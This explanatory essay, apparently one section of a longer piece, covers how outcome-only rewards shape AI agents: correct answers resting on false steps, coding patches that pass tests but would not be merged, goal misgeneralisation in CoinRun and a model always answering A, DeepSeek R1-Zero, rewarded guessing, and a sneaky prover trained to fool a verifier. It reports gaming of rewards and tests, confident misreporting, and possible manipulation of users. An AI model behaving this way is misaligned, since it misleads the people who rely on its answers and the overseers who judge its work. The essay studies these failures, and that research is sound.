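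One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model trained on answers first worked out, correctly, that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get the correct answer, 12. The researchers picked this example because it was especially bad, but it shows that the final answer can be right even when the sentence explaining the calculation is false.

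Rewarding right answers did not seem to destroy the model's existing sound habits. When Uesato and colleagues trained the imitating model further on right answers, its rate of wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its rate of faulty steps went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change well within the noise.

They also expect the problem to be worse outside mathematics, because a wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, while in other work a bad step can earn the agent more reward. For example, an assistant rewarded for satisfied users may do better by manipulating them.

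### Grading the proof

By 2025, rewarding language models for correct final answers had brought them close to full marks in several mathematics competitions that grade only the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and declared faulty proofs valid. This reward also can't be used for proof problems that have no final number to check.

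The DeepSeek team therefore trained a model, the verifier, to grade proofs. It gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier's own reward was at first

1 − |its grade − the expert's grade|

if it kept to the required format. This reward had the same weakness as a reward for right answers. A verifier that gave a bad proof the correct grade of 0 earned full reward even if the flaws it listed didn't exist. The team added a second model to check whether the listed flaws were real and justified the grade. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as this second model judged it, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. The grades alone would never have revealed that the reports needed improving.

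The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. The verifier's grade for the proof makes up 76% of its reward, and the quality of its self-assessment makes up the other 24%. If it writes a worthless proof but admits this and describes the flaws accurately, it earns 0.24. If it calls the same proof perfect, it earns nothing. With a lot of computing power for repeated checking and revision, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

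### How often do strong models get lucky?

Small models often reach right answers through faulty steps. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), between 50% and 69% of the correct answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had flawed reasoning, by the paper's own score. In *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning from a supplied text, 49.5% of solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text still ended in the right answer. Sometimes the model had ignored the text and used a remembered fact that happened to agree with it. The two papers' figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of correct answers and the second is a share of flawed solutions.

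*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on much harder questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions meant to be too hard for current systems. Physicists and language models then checked the 237 solutions for false steps, and the lead researcher settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained at least one false step.

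Most of those false steps were harmless, however. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or later repaired, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were calculation errors too small to change the result. The argument itself failed in only two solutions. One of these two problems asked, in part, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered that it goes down, but gave the decrease in amplitude as the reason, when the actual cause is the mute's added mass.

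Of the right answers, 1.3% rested on a failed argument, far below the rates for small models. The comparison isn't exact, because the studies define a fault differently. The researchers had also filtered out questions that a model could answer from memory, and the correct answers were known to their annotators, who may therefore have missed subtle errors in solutions that reached those answers. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that strong models routinely get hard answers right by luck.

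### Code that passes its tests

Software gives an agent more room to succeed without doing everything people want. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, describes a trial in which an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. Its code passed all of the project developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and found that none could be accepted into a project's main code without substantial extra work.

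Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the finding that none of the passing submissions was ready rests on four cases. The reasons are still informative:

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
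| Other faults, such as brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the code did its main job but a poor guide to everything else on the list, as one would expect if documentation and formatting are neutral sub-goals with respect to the tests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours.

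In a larger follow-up by METR (2026), the reviewers were four maintainers of three well-known projects rather than METR's own staff. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by agents built on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark in which a patch succeeds if it passes the project's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such judgements vary. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

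After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for style, but others because they broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. METR made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, but it was also harsh because the agents had a single attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

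Both studies show that a passing test is weak evidence of readability or documentation. Neither study compared agents with different training, so they don't show that training on tests caused the gap.

Having a fix merged isn't conclusive evidence either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines coding agents' fixes for slow software. More than a third of the fixes changed some tests, but only one in nine included a test of performance. In most of the merged fixes with tests, those tests also passed on the unfixed code. Such a test can't show that the fix works, but someone counting tests would still credit the agent for it.

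Tests can also fail an agent that has mastered the task. OpenAI warns that the tests attached to a real change can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check that change and not every valid solution. METR found this kind of failure on one of the 27 tasks for which its maintainers reviewed failed patches.

### The coin at the end of the level

In all these cases, someone could have found the fault by inspecting the agent's work. Inspection helps less when the agent does every step correctly in training and goes wrong only when circumstances change.

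CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

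This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, so the reward was not at fault. But in every training level, going right earned the same reward as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

In another of their games, an agent in a maze earns a reward for each chest it opens. Each chest uses up one key, so collecting keys is a required sub-goal. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which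 only showed the keys it already had.

The agent had clearly learned to collect keys, but not what they were for. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same pattern with shields. Their agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and each shield could destroy one monster. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present. In longer test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training had included the information it needed to tell the two goals apart, since it had earned points for apples and never for shields.

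Their example with a language model involves no reinforcement learning, but it concerns a behaviour people often want, asking when something is unclear. The researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues about sums with two unknown quantities. In each, the computer asked for the unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It had learned to ask a question first, which on sums with unknowns looks the same as knowing when a question is necessary.

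### Always choosing A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a language-model version of the coin experiment in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options, then trained two versions of each of ten small and medium-sized models with GRPO, the method that compares attempts within a group. They rewarded both versions for choosing the correct option, which was always A for one version and varied in position for the other. They then tested both versions with the options in random order.

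The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored about 67% after training with the correct answer in varied positions. After training with the answer always at A, it scored about 26%, close to guessing, and chose A 99% of the time. Forgotten mathematics doesn't fully explain the drop, because models often worked out the correct number, wrote it down and then chose A, even when A was a different number. For the 3-billion model, a second language model judged that this happened on 66% of the test questions. A stricter automatic check, which used only the last number in the reasoning, found it on 19%, so the true rate is uncertain.

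The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems instead of using the shortcut. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters dropped to 31% and chose A 94% of the time. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the reward, which was correct on every training question and the same for all the models.

### When success is better evidence

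These experiments deliberately gave agents an easy shortcut. Success is stronger evidence that an agent has mastered a task's parts when the agent has to cope with many situations and the task is hard to complete without them. How much stronger depends on how often a bad method succeeds.

Suppose a model reasons soundly in half of its attempts, and reaches the right answer in 90% of the sound attempts and 30% of the unsound ones. A quarter of its right answers then come from unsound reasoning. Training with a reward of 1 for each right answer should help, because sound attempts earn 0.6 more on average. If training raises the share of sound attempts to 90%, only about 4% of right answers come from unsound reasoning. But if unsound attempts succeed 80% of the time, nearly half of the right answers come from unsound reasoning before training, and sound attempts earn only 0.1 more. On questions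 where unsound reasoning almost never works, a right answer is strong evidence of sound reasoning even before training.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) provides evidence for this effect. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Models rewarded only for correct answers still improved by this measure. The improvement began early in training and carried over to new questions.

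A model may write correct reasoning that did not produce its answer. To test this, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at different points and made it answer immediately. If its confidence in the answer is the same with a tenth of the reasoning as with all of it, the rest made no difference. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of task, rewarding right answers. In 19 of them, the model's answers came to depend less on its reasoning.

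The exceptions support the case for hard tasks. When training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, the answers reliably came to depend more on the reasoning. On tasks where the answers ended up depending little on the reasoning, a model trained to answer without any reasoning improved about as much. The written steps were optional on those tasks, so success didn't show whether the model had used them.

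Adding a little variety to training can also remove a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made CoinRun agents far more likely to pursue it. In the shields example, training on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25 was enough to remove the shortcut, because the agent then met situations without monsters.

Slightly varying the training environment isn't always enough. In a maze game, an agent learned to run to the top right-hand corner, where a piece of cheese always lay. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a small area around the corner, the agent kept relying on location, and it stopped only when the area was quite large. A more basic difficulty, Shah and colleagues point out, is that designers have to guess in advance what to vary. The coin's position was easy to randomise once somebody had noticed that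 it mattered, but a real environment has many features that stay fixed throughout training. Even ten such features with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations, of which training in a single setting covers only one.

### Testing a sub-goal directly

Evaluators can check whether an agent has mastered a step by testing that step separately instead of relying on the final result. *SWE Atlas* (2026) does this for the writing of software tests. The benchmark first runs the agent's tests on working code, where they should pass. It then replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing, and the tests should fail. Tests that pass both times, like many of those in the merged performance fixes, get no credit. A language model also judges whether the tests cover everything they should.

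Checking the steps of an argument is harder, partly because the answer distracts the checker. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to find errors in the physics solutions, with and without seeing the correct answer. When a solution's answer was wrong, seeing the correct one raised the share of errors the models caught by about 30 percentage points. When the answer was right but a step was false, seeing it did not help, and the share fell by 8 points, which is within the margin of error. The models seem to have relied more on comparing answers than on checking the steps.

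The researchers confirmed this by telling seven of the models that a wrong answer was correct. They used solutions in which the same model, working without an answer, had already found the exact step that went wrong. After being told that the wrong answer was correct, the model judged the solution free of errors in 55% of these cases. A fair test of the steps therefore withholds the answer from whoever grades them. Even then, there may be no clear standard to grade against. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators chose the same first wrong step only 43% of the time.

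If an agent can complete a task without using the skill being tested, the tester can remove the alternative. During METR's 2025 trial, the agent sometimes found the human developer's finished solution on the web. METR excluded those runs because they tested the agent's ability to search rather than to program. Similarly, the physics researchers dropped multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answers. For the parcel robot, the tester would send the caretaker home.

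Changing the setting reveals an agent's goal only if the possible goals would lead to different behaviour there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) illustrates this with the game of keys and chests. In a level with three keys and ten chests, an agent that wants chests behaves much like one that also values keys for their own sake, because both soon open every chest they can. Their behaviour differs more clearly in a level with ten keys and three chests, where the second agent makes long detours for keys it can't use.

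The tester also needs to know how often an agent would succeed by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence of even partial mastery. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the small difference, and the trained agent did not seek out the coin. In one level, it ran past the coin to the end and jumped up and down there indefinitely.

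A well-chosen change to the environment can narrow down which goal an agent is pursuing. The CoinRun agents' behavior fit both "go right" and "go to the wall at the end", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

None of these tests separates an agent that can't perform a step from one that can but doesn't. To tell them apart, Shah and colleagues suggest comparing how quickly the behaviour appears with a little extra training and with training from scratch. Among the models that always chose A, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model almost never contradicted its own reasoning after 200 more training steps with the options shuffled, which suggests that it had been able to choose correctly all along. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still contradicted its reasoning on about a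 quarter of the questions. On general-knowledge questions that weren't used in the training, two of its three runs still chose A about 84% of the time.

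## What do language models learn when only correct answers are rewarded?

A training set in which the answer is always A is artificial. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran a much larger and more realistic trial with R1-Zero, the language model that began to check its own work. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to continue text, and skipped the usual step of training it to imitate worked examples. R1-Zero is from January 2025, and newer models are much stronger, but it is still a useful case because its reward was so simple. DeepSeek also trained a more polished model, R1, from the same base and published test results for each stage, which makes R1-Zero more useful to study.

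### What appeared without its own reward

*DeepSeek-R1* describes training R1-Zero with a reward that gave equal weight to correct answers and to format, which meant putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. DeepSeek therefore required the model to write some reasoning, but the reasoning did not have to be long or good.

During training, which used 10,400 updates and about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's reasoning also grew steadily longer, and the model increasingly revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches.

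DeepSeek measured this re-checking by counting ten words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify". Their number rose five- to sevenfold during training. This is a rough measure, because the list also includes "but" and "however", and longer text contains more of every word. R1-Zero hardly used "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and far more after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learned different kinds of reflection at different stages. But at step 8,200 the company also doubled the maximum length of an answer, to 65,536 tokens, which may have made re-checking more worthwhile.

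### What did not appear

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its summary for the user contained only the final answer. It was also weak at general writing and at answering open-ended questions. A program that checks a final number gives the same reward whether the reasoning is in one language or two, so most of the qualities R1-Zero lacked were neutral sub-goals.

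DeepSeek also trained an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base with conventional methods. It scored 86.1% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of an answer, while R1-Zero scored 46.6%, so the base model's limits don't explain R1-Zero's weakness. On AIME 2024, a math exam, R1-Zero did better than DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.2%.

To make R1, DeepSeek alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's percentage scores after each stage. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, a version of GPT-4 compares the model's answers to open-ended requests with those of another model.

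| Model | What DeepSeek had just done | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rewarded correct answers and format | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Started again from the base model, with imitation of a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Rewarded correct answers and consistent language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
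| Dev3 | Had the base model imitate 800,000 examples, about a quarter of them not about reasoning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Rewarded correct answers and consistent language, with preference rewards in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

R1 scores only about two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but 37 to 63 points higher on the other three tests. Not all of this improvement came from the preference rewards. About 25 of the 37 points on IF-Eval appeared after the first round of imitation, before DeepSeek used any preference reward. On AlpacaEval, the first round of imitation and the final stage each added about 25 points. The final stage also introduced new kinds of request along with the preference rewards, so comparing R1-Zero with R1 is not a clean ablation (an experiment that adds or removes one ingredient and keeps everything else the same).

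The step from Dev1 to Dev2 comes closer to isolating the effect of rewarding correct answers. AIME accuracy rose by 15 points, while IF-Eval barely changed, AlpacaEval rose by about 6 points, and ArenaHard fell by about 4. This is what one would expect if following instructions and writing well have little effect on whether the answer is correct.

The ArenaHard gain in the last stage calls for some caution, because R1 may have learned to suit ArenaHard's kind of judge in particular. The helpfulness preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, which compared answers using ArenaHard's own format for instructing a judge. One sentence in those instructions was to treat asking for clarification as more helpful than making assumptions when a request is ambiguous. That sentence added a behaviour people want to R1's training, one that R1-Zero's reward had not covered. DeepSeek limited the preference stage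 to 400 steps because more of it could lead to reward hacking.

### Paying for one language

The first three stages of R1 included one remedy that DeepSeek also tested by itself. The language-consistency reward is

number of words in the target language / number of words in the reasoning

and DeepSeek added it directly to the rest of the reward. Reasoning with 800 of its 1,000 words in the right language therefore earns 0.8. Raising that to 1,000 words is worth another 0.2, as much as a 20-point increase in the chance of a correct answer, which earns 1. The formula would have allowed a large sacrifice of accuracy for tidier language.

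The loss in performance was small. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Consistency stayed stable with the reward and gradually got worse without it. Mathematics results were about the same, and coding results were slightly worse with the reward. This comparison is cleaner than the one between R1-Zero and R1, though it covers only one small model.

The gradual decline means that training on correct answers made mixed language more common, so it wasn't simply left over from the base model. The habit may have spread by chance, as habits that don't affect the reward can, or switching languages may sometimes have helped the model solve a problem. The loss in coding fits the second explanation but is too small to show which is right.

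### Did the reward create self-reflection?

DeepSeek-V3-Base already re-checked its work fairly often before it was trained into R1-Zero, although DeepSeek presented re-checking as something R1-Zero had developed by itself. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base model 500 MATH problems in R1-Zero's prompt format. They searched the answers for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", and had another language model confirm the cases. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, so training had strengthened the habit.

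This fits DeepSeek's own account of the base model, whose training text included a lot of math and code, with many examples of step-by-step reasoning, and some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. If a base model sometimes stops to reconsider, the reward can reinforce that behavior.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether self-reflection made R1-Zero more accurate. They took the problems on which it had reflected at least once in eight attempts, and sampled 100 answers to each. On nearly half of these problems, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than the ones without it. This is weaker evidence against self-reflection than it may seem, because the model might reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly. Self-reflection could then improve those answers and still leave them no more accurate than the rest. The researchers also note that self-reflection may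 help the model explore during training, which they didn't test.

Liu and colleagues make a stronger case that some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers may have come from the training algorithm and not from any benefit of longer thought. Standard GRPO divides each answer's update by the number of tokens in the answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.001 in an answer of 1,000 tokens but only −0.0002 in one of 5,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its answers still grew longer as it improved, but unlike with standard GRPO, they stopped growing once progress slowed. Its wrong answers were also much shorter, and the model was no less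 accurate.

The reward made self-reflection more common in R1-Zero, but the habit already existed, so it is too strong to claim that the reward created it. Liu and colleagues confirm that the reward also made the model far better at mathematics. Reward can still produce new behaviour in other settings. In Go, AlphaZero started from random moves and discovered new openings, but every game it played against itself had a winner, so it always had something to learn from.

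How much a language model improves depends heavily on its starting point. Liu and colleagues applied the same kind of training to three versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and averaged the results over five mathematics tests. The plain version improved from 3.3% to 6.8%. A version previously trained on extra mathematical text improved from 6.0% to 14.8%. A third version, previously trained on that text and on many questions with their answers, improved from 0.1% to 20.7%, so a model with a low initial score can still have abilities for the reward to bring out. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that rewarding correct results can fail to teach even very simple combinations of steps if the base model is poor.

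### Why guessing pays

People who rely on a model's answers also want to know when to doubt them. The model can help by answering "I don't know" or by giving a confidence level with its answer. Confidence levels are well calibrated if they match the model's success rate, so that about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are right.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that a right-or-wrong reward discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. The researchers asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.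 Even a random date would be right about once in 365 tries, so its expected score is slightly higher than the score for not answering.

Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so developers who want high scores have a reason to build models that guess. The same arithmetic applies to a training reward that counts only correct answers. If a lucky guess is the only correct answer among 16 attempts at a question, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9. An attempt that admits ignorance gets −0.26, the same as a wrong guess.

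Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. If it is only 80% sure, its expected score would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should say that it doesn't know. At exactly 90%, both choices have the same expected score.

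### Rewarding honest confidence

If a model has to answer and then state its confidence, a reward for correctness alone is the same whether it claims 50% or 100%. Admitting ignorance is a costly sub-goal under such a reward, but calibrated confidence is a neutral one, so designers can encourage it without working against the main goal. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this by adding a second term. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

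c − (q − c)²

Suppose the answer has a 70% chance of being right. The model's expected reward is 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating p, and that reward is p². Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

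The logarithmic score, another common measure of calibration, lacks this second property. With it, an honest model would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average for an answer with a 50% chance of being right. The model could earn 0 instead by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

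| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model was right more often, not because it became less confident. A model that is right 63% of the time and always gives 100% confidence has an error of exactly 0.37. At 53.9% accuracy, the same constant confidence gives an error of 0.46, the figure for the other tests. The model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

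The researchers tested whether a prompt could replace the extra reward. They told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained for calibration had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. However, its calibration was much worse on unfamiliar tests, and it could still be highly confident in several answers that contradicted one another.

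Two papers from 2026 confirm the problem and find faults in the remedy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers made Qwen3-8B more accurate but also raised a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. It also found that existing methods for improving calibration reduced accuracy, though the loss on HotpotQA was under one point. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that models trained on code state only a few levels of confidence and use the same ones for right and wrong answers, even when trained with the reward that Damani and colleagues designed.

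The two remedies proposed since then rely less on reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reads the model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains that number directly, instead of rewarding a written percentage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a round of imitation training before reinforcement learning. The model learns to attach low confidence to its wrong answers without learning to reproduce those answers, and afterwards its stated confidence is less concentrated on a few values.

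### Reasoning that others can check

R1-Zero's unreadable working had a precedent. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the models became accurate, but their solutions looked very different from human ones, and people with limited time found them hard to judge.

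Kirchner and colleagues then added a smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained the larger model both as a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a sneaky prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The improvement suggests that solutions a small model can check are also easier for people to check. The helpful prover was more accurate than before training but less accurate than a model rewarded only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

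More recently, Yu and colleagues tested 40 kinds of task and also found that some answers depend little on the written reasoning. To test whether the reasoning was clear enough to follow, they deleted the final answer from it and gave the rest to a second language model, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the second model gave the same answer both times. Rewarding correct answers made the reasoning sufficient less often on 17 of the 40 tasks. When the trained model had to rotate and crop grids of numbers, for example, it got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

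Here too, the starting point mattered. The clearer the model's reasoning on a task was before training, the clearer it tended to be afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.62. On eight tasks where the reasoning had become almost useless to a reader, Yu and colleagues had the model imitate clear explanations before reinforcement learning. With two to eight explanations, the score after reinforcement learning was between 0.45 and 0.5, compared with less than 0.1 without any. With 512, it was about 0.75.

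Adding the score to the reward also worked, and it didn't reduce accuracy. A model could inflate its score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes any restatement of the question, and the reasoning still improved.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 12 finished open models using about 84,000 pieces of their reasoning. To measure how useful the reasoning was, they gave weaker models longer and longer opening portions of each piece and recorded how often those models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write slightly less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came eleventh for usefulness, while DeepSeek-R1, which had imitated readable solutions, came third. Shorter reasoning wasn't reliably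 more useful. Gemma-3-12B wrote the least, at 686 tokens on average, and came seventh. The models differ in size and training text, among other things, so the ranking can't show whether rewarding correct answers made their reasoning less useful.

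## What happens to collaboration when agents are rewarded only for finishing tasks?

Readable reasoning helps people check an agent's finished work, but people also take part during the work because their requests often leave out details the agent needs. An agent can finish its task and still waste their time or ignore how they like to work. Inspecting the result wouldn't reveal these problems, whereas a reviewer can see that code isn't fit to merge even if it passes its tests.

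### When a task reward favours asking

Suppose the parcel robot has a parcel for "J. Smith", and two people in the building have that name. The robot earns 10 for delivering to the right person, and its designers don't discount rewards. If both Smiths are equally likely, guessing earns 5 on average. Phoning the sender to ask earns 10, so the task reward supports the helpful sub-goal of asking.

Now suppose that 19 in 20 such parcels are for the same J. Smith. Always choosing her earns 9.5 on average, but phoning still earns 10, so the robot learns to phone every time, even though it would have guessed correctly in 19 of 20 cases. The senders may find these calls tiresome, but the reward doesn't account for their time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a call that takes one step, phoning would be worth only 9, so the robot would stop phoning and always choose her. But the discount only accounts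 for the robot's own delay, so a question that took an hour of the sender's time without delaying the robot would not reduce its reward.

A task reward can therefore teach an agent to ask, but it gives the agent no reason to spare the person who answers.

### An experiment with three rewards

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how a task reward affects collaboration in language-model agents. They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, on two tasks. In the software task, the agent has to find which functions in a large codebase need changing to fix a reported problem. Its F1 score falls if it names wrong functions or misses right ones. In the research task, the agent has to answer a difficult question by searching a collection of documents.

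The original requests were precise, so another language model rewrote them to be vague. The average software request shrank from 194 words to 11. One research question originally gave the dates on which a child had gone missing over several years and the child's age each time. The vague version asked only what colour shirt "they" were last seen wearing when they went missing in 2018. The agent could ask a simulated user questions. The small model GPT-5-Nano played the user and had the precise version.

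Each simulated user also had one of 20 preferences about the agent's questions. Some wanted each question to be a single short sentence or to offer a choice of answers, some would answer only at the start, and some wanted no questions at all. The researchers kept eight preferences out of training for testing. Most of these were deliberately odd, such as wanting a joke in every question or questions written entirely in capital letters. Two of the 20 preferences, including having no particular preference, required nothing of the agent. None concerned the work itself, such as how readable a piece of code should be.

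The full reward was a sum of three parts:

| Part | What the agent earns |
|---|---|
| Task | Up to 1 for succeeding |
| Questions | +0.05 if all its questions are easy to answer; −0.1 for each one the user can't answer; −0.5 for each one that would make the user do extra work |
| Preference | +0.05 for complying; a penalty for breaking it that depends on the preference |

A question counts as easy if the precise request contains the answer, and as extra work if the user has to consult documentation or explore the code. An agent that succeeds after asking one easy question and one unanswerable one, both in the preferred style, earns 1 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.95. If the second question instead makes the user search the code, the agent earns 0.55. The agent loses 0.1 for a question that is too long for a user who likes short ones, and 1 for any question to a user who wants none, which is as much as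 completing the task earns.

### What happened to the unrewarded behaviour

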